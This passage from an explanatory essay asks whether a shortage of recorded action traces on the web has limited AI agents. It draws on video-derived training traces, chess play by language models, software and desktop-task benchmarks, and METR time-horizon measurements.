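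More recent projects apply the same idea to ordinary software. *Watch and Learn* (2025) describes a model that compares two consecutive screens and identifies one of six basic actions, such as a click, a scroll or typing. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, went through the whole process with tutorials from YouTube:

1. They collected 55,000 videos and used a program that detects the mouse pointer to find the parts that showed someone using a computer.
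2. A model found each action and the moment it happened. The researchers had trained it on 154 hours of recordings with a log of every click and key press.
3. A second model worked out the details, such as where the person clicked or what they typed.
4. GPT-5 wrote a short thought to go before each action.

The 39,000 processed videos produced 1.52 million steps, or about 26 billion tokens. That is more than three times the estimated size of the three sets of human demonstrations described earlier. The traces were also longer, averaging 39 steps compared with about 17 in MolmoWeb. The web therefore contained more records of people at work than a search of its text would suggest.

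Lu and colleagues give no total cost, but avoiding manual labels made the traces less accurate. In a check on unfamiliar tutorials, the first model found about 70% of the actions, and the second got the details right for 66% of the actions the researchers sampled. Together, these figures imply the process recovered a little under half of all actions correctly. It was worst at individual key presses, finding only 8% of them in a larger test, because pressing a key often has little visible effect. Meta hoped to capture keyboard shortcuts, among other skills, by recording its employees, and video seems to be a poor substitute for those recordings.

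Even so, the videos helped. A model with 7 billion parameters completed 9.3% of the desktop tasks in the OSWorld-Verified benchmark after training on human demonstrations. When it trained on the video traces first, it completed 14.1% with a limit of 20 steps and 15.8% with a limit of 50. The model without video training gained nothing from the extra steps. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the long videos taught the other model to persist and recover from mistakes. But they didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of other material, so some of the gain could have come from extra practice at reading screens.

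### What a rebuilt trace gets wrong

The conversions differ in which parts of the trace are real:

| Starting material | Real | Inferred or invented |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | The finished text | All of the thinking |
| Tutorials, without a browser | The goal and recommended steps | What the person would have seen |
| Tutorials, followed in a browser | The steps, the web pages and the agent's own mistakes | The agent's stated reasons |
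| Software repositories | The contents of the files | The order of work and all of the thinking |
| Screen recordings | The screens and their order | The thinking and many details of the actions |

A common weakness of inferred thoughts is that the model writing them usually has access to what happened next. GPT-4o-mini received each passage before explaining how its author had arrived at it. Zeng and colleagues' planning agent had the complete repository, and GPT-5 received the screen that followed each action.

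Hindsight of this kind removes the uncertainty from a task. Suppose an engineer finds that a website is down, suspects the network, spends an hour testing it and then discovers that a disk is full. A model given the cause in advance will probably write a trace in which the engineer checks the disk first. The trace would be plausible, and a model trained on it could learn a useful fix, but not when to stop testing the network. It might also learn to act as if it had information that it couldn't have, much like the model in Ortega and colleagues' example of the two boxes.

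A developer could ask for traces with mistakes in them, but these would be mistakes that a model can already predict. Many real surprises come from details nobody wrote down, such as a fault in one version of a program. Screen recordings can capture some of these, although someone making a tutorial has good reason to rehearse first and cut anything that goes wrong.

Running the task in a live environment solves much of this problem, because the software's responses don't depend on a model's predictions. The resulting trace contains the agent's errors instead of those of the person who first did the work. This may be an advantage, since an agent's typical mistakes may differ from a person's. A developer who has a finished program, its tests and a computer to run them on may therefore have little need for the program's real history.

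The same approach is much harder to use for work that depends on other people. An agent can attempt a programming task a thousand times, starting from the same files each time, but it can't test a thousand versions of an appeal on the same donors, because they would remember the earlier ones. A developer could use a model to simulate the donors, but their replies would then be invented too.

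## Comparisons across skills and over time

Comparing skills is another way to test the explanation, because the web contains far more material for some skills than for others. If the supply of action traces determines what models can do, models should be strongest at skills where complete traces are common and weakest where they are rare.

Software fits this prediction, although its automatic tests could explain the same result. Chess fits it badly, since billions of complete games are public, yet several leading models of early 2026 still played poorly. Changes over time are also hard to attribute to the web. Between 2023 and 2026, the length of software task that the best agents could complete grew more than 250-fold, much faster than the web's contents could have changed. A shortage of traces may have delayed that growth but didn't prevent it.

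### Five skills side by side

The software results in the table are time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

| Skill | Finished examples | Public traces | Automatic check | Typical task | Results published in 2025 and 2026 | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | Very common | Rare; debates seldom record whether anyone changed their mind | No | A conversation of about nine minutes | 2025: GPT-4o moved opinion by 9 to 12 points. 2026: AI moved it 4.6 points more than elite debaters did | Unequal human comparison groups |
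| Chess | Billions of games | The same games, without the players' thoughts | Yes | One game, often about 40 moves a side | 2025: only one model in a large test beat the average online player. 2026: very uneven, with Google's models far ahead | Checkable rewards |
| Software work | Very common | Common, but mostly partial | Yes, where there are tests | Minutes to days | 2025: a time horizon of two to four hours for GPT-5. 2026: at least 16 hours | Checkable rewards |
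| Computer use | Common, as documents and web pages | Rare and mostly short | Only in environments built for it | About two minutes in older tests, 1.6 hours in newer ones | 2025: GPT-4o completed 13.1% of tasks on simulated websites. 2026: the best agents fully completed 21% to 42% of long desktop tasks | Accumulation of errors over many steps |
| Long fiction or humour | Very common | Rare; few writers publish their drafts | No | Months for a novel, seconds for a joke | No common score; results depend on who reads the text | Unequal human comparison groups |

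These results are in different units, so they can't show which skill is most advanced. The changes within each row are more useful. GPT-4o was already persuasive when it could complete only about one in eight simulated web tasks, and agents have since improved much more than persuaders, which is the order the explanation predicts. But persuasion may have had less room to improve, since a nine-minute conversation can change the average opinion by only a limited amount.

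### Chess in 2023

Chess should be an easy case for the explanation, because public game records lack little except the players' thoughts.

One early model did play surprisingly well. Slatton (2023) reported that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at around 1800 Elo. Elo is the usual rating scale for chess players, and a difference of d points gives the stronger player an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

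where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player 200 points ahead would therefore expect to score about 76%. The model beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting rated 1700, lost respectably at one rated 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. Other estimates are similar. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites one of about 1750, and a correction to the blog post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* gives 1800 to 2000.

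The model had nothing built specially for chess and continued a list of moves as it would continue a sentence. Carlini gave it the start of the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. A good player would respond by developing their pieces, but the model brought out its own king, probably because people who face the Bongcloud often join in the joke. It was predicting what a person would play, which is often but not always a good move.

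GPT-4, an older but generally more capable model, did much worse in its chat version. Slatton had hoped to get a bot of about 1000 Elo from it, but it lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead, even when he described the board in detail. Rauno lists four explanations that the blogger dynomight proposed for such differences:

1. Large models learn chess in pretraining, but the training that turns them into assistants damages the skill.
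2. OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games than other models.
3. Some versions of the transformer, the type of network behind these models, suit chess better than others.
4. Different kinds of training data compete, so a model learns chess only if games make up a large enough share.

The second and fourth explanations are close to the composition premise, but GPT-4 is a problem for both. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper that says GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. The chat version played badly even though that data included good traces. OpenAI hasn't said how many games each model was trained on, so GPT-4 may have had too few.

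There is some support for the first explanation, at least for OpenAI's models. In tests by Adam Karvonen that Rauno describes, GPT-4 lost many of its games by proposing illegal moves. This suggests that it had trouble keeping track of the board, or giving its moves in the right form, as well as choosing good ones. Willison reports that including three worked examples in the prompt greatly improved performance, and that having a model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next also helped. A model can evidently learn more about chess from its corpus than it shows in an ordinary chat. But dynomight found a much smaller gap between base and chat versions in other model families, so assistant training doesn't always harm chess play as much.

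### What chess data can teach

Models trained specifically on chess leave little doubt that game records can teach the skill. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to give the best move for a position written as text, and it reached 1788 Elo. A Llama model in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reached an estimated 2630 Elo, which would make it stronger than about 90% of human grandmasters.

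The same paper gives an example of a model learning exactly what its corpus contained. A smaller model, trained on games in which a strong chess program always played White, had an estimated rating of about 2000 as White but only 1301 overall. Its training data included thousands of examples of how to win as White but few of how to win as Black. This supports the learning premise well, but the model trained on little besides chess, which makes up a tiny part of a general model's training data.

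General models remained weak chess players through 2025. *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimates their ratings by matching them against a chess program with known skill levels. Of the models it evaluated, only OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, did better than the average chess.com player, who is rated about 611. None came near the 1800 rating reported for an OpenAI model two years earlier.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models as of February 2026. Each pair played 40 games. Before every move, the model received the position and the full list of earlier moves, but not a list of legal ones. If it proposed an illegal move, it could try again up to three times, and it lost the game if none of those tries was legal. The ratings below use the researchers' own scale, which sets the weakest model to 0, so they can't be compared with human ratings.

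| Model | Chess rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 |
| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
| Grok 4 | 773 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 |

If these ratings work like ordinary Elo, Gemini 3 Pro's expected score against Claude Opus 4.5 is above 99%. The best models had probably become much better than the average online player, since o3 was already above average and the Gemini models were well ahead of o3.

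The models were roughly level in the opening and differed in the middle of the game. Weaker models also proposed more illegal moves as games went on. This would be expected if they had learned openings by frequency, because the same opening positions occur in millions of public games while most later positions occur in only one. But it isn't strong evidence, since an advantage also takes time to build up between human players. Starting the games from 20 popular openings left the overall ranking much the same.

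The explanation fits the differences between developers least well. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can all download the same games, so the public supply of traces can't explain why one company's models play so much better than another's. Claude Opus 4.5 also wasn't a weak agent in general. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks as about 4.9 hours. The rankings also changed from game to game. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at chess, lost money overall at poker, while GPT-5.2 won the most.

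Even a large public supply of data may not reach a model. A chess game written as text usually ends with a result such as 1–0, and annotators put their comments in curly brackets. The cleaning rules behind C4 would have deleted any line ending in such a result and any page containing a curly bracket. A developer who wanted a model to play chess would have to add the games deliberately, and few customers pay for a language model to play chess when free programs play far better.

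Chess therefore shows that the traces available on the web can differ from those in a model's training data, a distinction the composition premise tends to obscure. It also shows that a skill with plentiful traces, exact rules and an automatically determined result can still develop slowly if developers have little reason to train for it.

### Software and its tests

Developers have strong reasons to train models for software work. Software has the richest public record of work, although most of its commits, issues and pull requests capture only part of what was done, and agents perform best in this field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1. The much smaller Nvidia model described earlier solved 15.7% of DeepSWE's long tasks. By September 2026, then, the strongest agents could do such work despite the missing traces. Harder tests still leave room for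 improvement. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra solved 57.9% of tasks, up from 37.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This seems to fit the explanation, but a developer can also run a program to find out whether it works, and so reward a model for success without showing it how anyone else succeeded. Public repositories provide both advantages, because they contain code to read, a partial history of the work, and often tests.

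Automatic tests can check whole programs, as they do in ProgramBench. Anthropic describes it as a set of 200 tasks in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The originals range from small utilities to large systems such as the database SQLite. More than 247,000 tests compare how the copies and the originals behave. On the 166 tasks that Anthropic considered reliable, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the tests.

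Because the original program supplies the right answers, the training task doesn't require a record of how programmers wrote it. In principle, a developer could turn almost any finished program into such a task. The model might also have memorized some of the source code in pretraining, since the targets are well-known open-source projects. A high score could therefore come from finished examples, partial records, practice with automatic rewards, or all three.

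Software work that has the same data but no automatic check would help show whether data supply or rewards explain agents' success in software. The closest available comparison comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm. Tests can confirm that a function returns the right number, but not that another programmer would want to maintain it. The web has plenty of well-written code, so a lack of examples is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. This favours rewards as the explanation, but doesn't settle the matter, because scoring the work as a whole is also a stricter standard.

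### Long tasks on a computer

Ordinary computer work lacks both of software's advantages. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces 108 desktop tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original OSWorld.

Building the benchmark also tested the composition premise. Its developers found that people rarely publish complete professional workflows, because these involve sensitive data, private tools or specialised conventions. Public material tended to be introductory tutorials and isolated problems, so trained annotators had to devise about 90% of the final tasks after studying the software and reading tutorials and forum discussions.

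The full completion score is the share of tasks in which the agent satisfies every checkpoint, and a task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial credit score is the average share of the available points that the agent earns. An agent that fills in an expense claim correctly but attaches the wrong receipt might get most of the points and still fail the task.

| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion (%) | Partial credit (%) | Version of the tasks |
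|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The benchmark's developers | 13.0 | 49.5 | June |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's developers | 20.6 | 54.8 | June |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4 | 68.3 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0 | 66.9 | August |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6 | 75.4 | August, with corrections |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7 | 77.9 | August, with corrections |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 72.6 | August, offline tasks only |

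The results for Muse Spark and for Snorkel AI's test come from Steel.dev, which collects published scores. Claude Opus 5 appears twice, with full-completion scores eight points apart, so differences of that size may reflect the test conditions more than the model. Anthropic corrected some tasks and grading scripts before its test, and says its results aren't directly comparable with those on earlier releases.

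Confusing full-completion scores with partial-credit scores would be a worse mistake. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 62.6%, but didn't say in that sentence which kind of score it was. Steel.dev lists it as partial credit. Comparing it with Claude Opus 4.8's full-completion score of 20.6% would make the newer model look three times as good. The fair comparison is with Opus 4.8's partial-credit score of 54.8%. Lists of results also differ, since Epoch AI charts full completion and Steel.dev ranks models by partial credit.

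Agents do far better on short tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original benchmark, and a table in R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 85.0%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AndroidWorld, a similar benchmark for phones, as saturated for specialised agents on simple tasks in a single app. Short tasks also make up most of the public traces recorded from people.

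In *OSWorld 2.0*, completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

The kinds of failure are more informative than the scores. The agents could generally click, type and write code, but they failed because they forgot a stated requirement, missed an email that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check the result. They were weakest when they had to find information that the instructions didn't give. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them.

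A finished expense claim doesn't show that someone noticed a new email and changed an amount, or that they paused to ask which receipt was correct, so it would teach a model little about doing either. A full action trace would show both. The pattern of failure is therefore close to what one would expect from models trained on too few traces of long tasks. But their developers haven't said how many such traces they used, so it's unclear whether models trained on more of them failed less often.

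### Fiction and humour

Writing a novel is also a long task, but the web has many finished stories and jokes. Fiction and humour therefore offer a way to test whether finished examples alone are enough for a model to learn a skill.

A joke, like a fundraising letter, is short, and writing it completes the task. If abundant examples are enough, models should write good jokes for the same reason that they write persuasive letters. But joke collections, like letter collections, rarely record how people reacted. Forum votes are some evidence of which jokes are funny, though people also vote for jokes they have seen before.

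Writing a novel is a long process that the published book doesn't show. A novelist may drop a character after 200 pages or rewrite the opening once the ending is clear. If the absence of such decisions from training data explains where models are weak, they should do well at a single scene and less well at a whole novel. Plans could make up for some of the missing process, as they did for AgentFounder's web searches.

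Any test would also need a carefully chosen human comparison group. A model that looks brilliant beside randomly chosen adults could easily look mediocre beside published novelists. A fairer test would give models and professional writers the same brief for both a scene and a full-length story, not tell readers who wrote what, and compare how much each group's ratings fell from the scene to the story. If both fell equally, the missing drafts probably wouldn't matter much.

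### Measuring time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best long-running measure of agents, though almost entirely for technical work. METR pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

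Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h were 16 hours and β were 1, the agent would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to four hours. An agent's 80% horizon is always much shorter than its 50% horizon, as Metavert points out, and it is a better guide to how much work people can safely hand over.

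METR's January 2026 table listed a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026 and added to its chart that May, reached at least 16 hours. That is about 274 times GPT-4's horizon, or a little over eight doublings in three years. The first four doublings took nearly two years, and the next four took about 13 months.

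These figures need several cautions:

- METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest figure is only a lower bound.
- The uncertainty is large even for shorter horizons. Metavert gives a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.5.
- The choice of tasks matters. METR gives GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours and 17 minutes in its explanation of the method, but its January table, which used a larger set of tasks, put it at 214 minutes. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations.
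- The people who set the times were skilled but new to each task. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace two days of an experienced employee's work.
- The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

The earliest models are the hardest to compare. When METR (2026) introduced the larger set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because they would have needed significant changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. The explanation mainly concerns models of that period, so the current measurements begin a little too late to test it directly.

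A task's difficulty also depends on more than its length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It had evidently learned some kinds of long task well and others hardly at all. The proposed explanation, familiarity with certain kinds of work, could account for this pattern, but METR's figures don't show what the model was trained on.

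### A delay instead of a ceiling

The web's composition can't have changed fast enough to cause this growth. A crawl contains pages from many years, so new pages alter the mixture slowly. Even if the number of traces on the web had doubled every year, it would have grown only eightfold in three years, compared with a 274-fold increase in the time horizon.

Skill doesn't have to increase in proportion to data. If a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, a small increase in data can take it past that minimum. A larger model trained on more text might also learn rare skills from a web that had hardly changed. But in both cases more training would cause the improvement, and the scarcity of traces would affect only its timing.

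The data developers train on can change much faster. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Traces made up about a tenth of the mid-training data that Singhal and colleagues used. That share is 77 times what all three sets of human demonstrations combined would have had in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. A developer can make such a change between one model and the next.

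The time horizon grew faster after early 2025, when developers were producing large numbers of synthetic traces, which is consistent with the traces having contributed. But reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was expanding in the same period. It produces traces and rewards together, so the dates don't separate their effects any better than the comparison of skills does.

METR's follow-up work suggests that the shortage of traces has delayed agents' progress rather than stopped it. METR found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, but with very different time horizons at any given date. That pattern fits a delay, in which fields with few traces start later and then improve in much the same way as software. If the shortage were a limit, progress would have stopped once models had learned what they could from the few traces on the web.

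The size of such a delay is easy to estimate if both fields improve at the same rate. When one field's horizon is r times another's and both double every T months, the second is behind by

lag = T log₂ r

Eight doublings in three years is one every four and a half months. At that rate, a field whose horizon is a sixteenth of software's would be 18 months behind. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and a thousandfold difference would put a field nearly four years behind.

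*OSWorld 2.0* allows a rough estimate of how far office work lags behind software. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks that take under 45 minutes, so their 50% horizon on office work was probably under 45 minutes. METR's 16-hour horizon for software is about 21 times as long, which implies a lag of at least 20 months. The comparison is very loose, because METR tested a different model and *OSWorld 2.0* required agents to pass every checkpoint. Full completion rose from 20.6% in June to over 30% in later tests, which suggests that agents are still improving at office work, although the tasks had changed somewhat.

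Both estimates assume that every field will keep improving at the same rate. This assumption is least certain for work that depends on other people, such as fundraising, where agents can't practise on millions of checkable tasks as they do in software. The delay there could be much longer than one estimated from the software figures.
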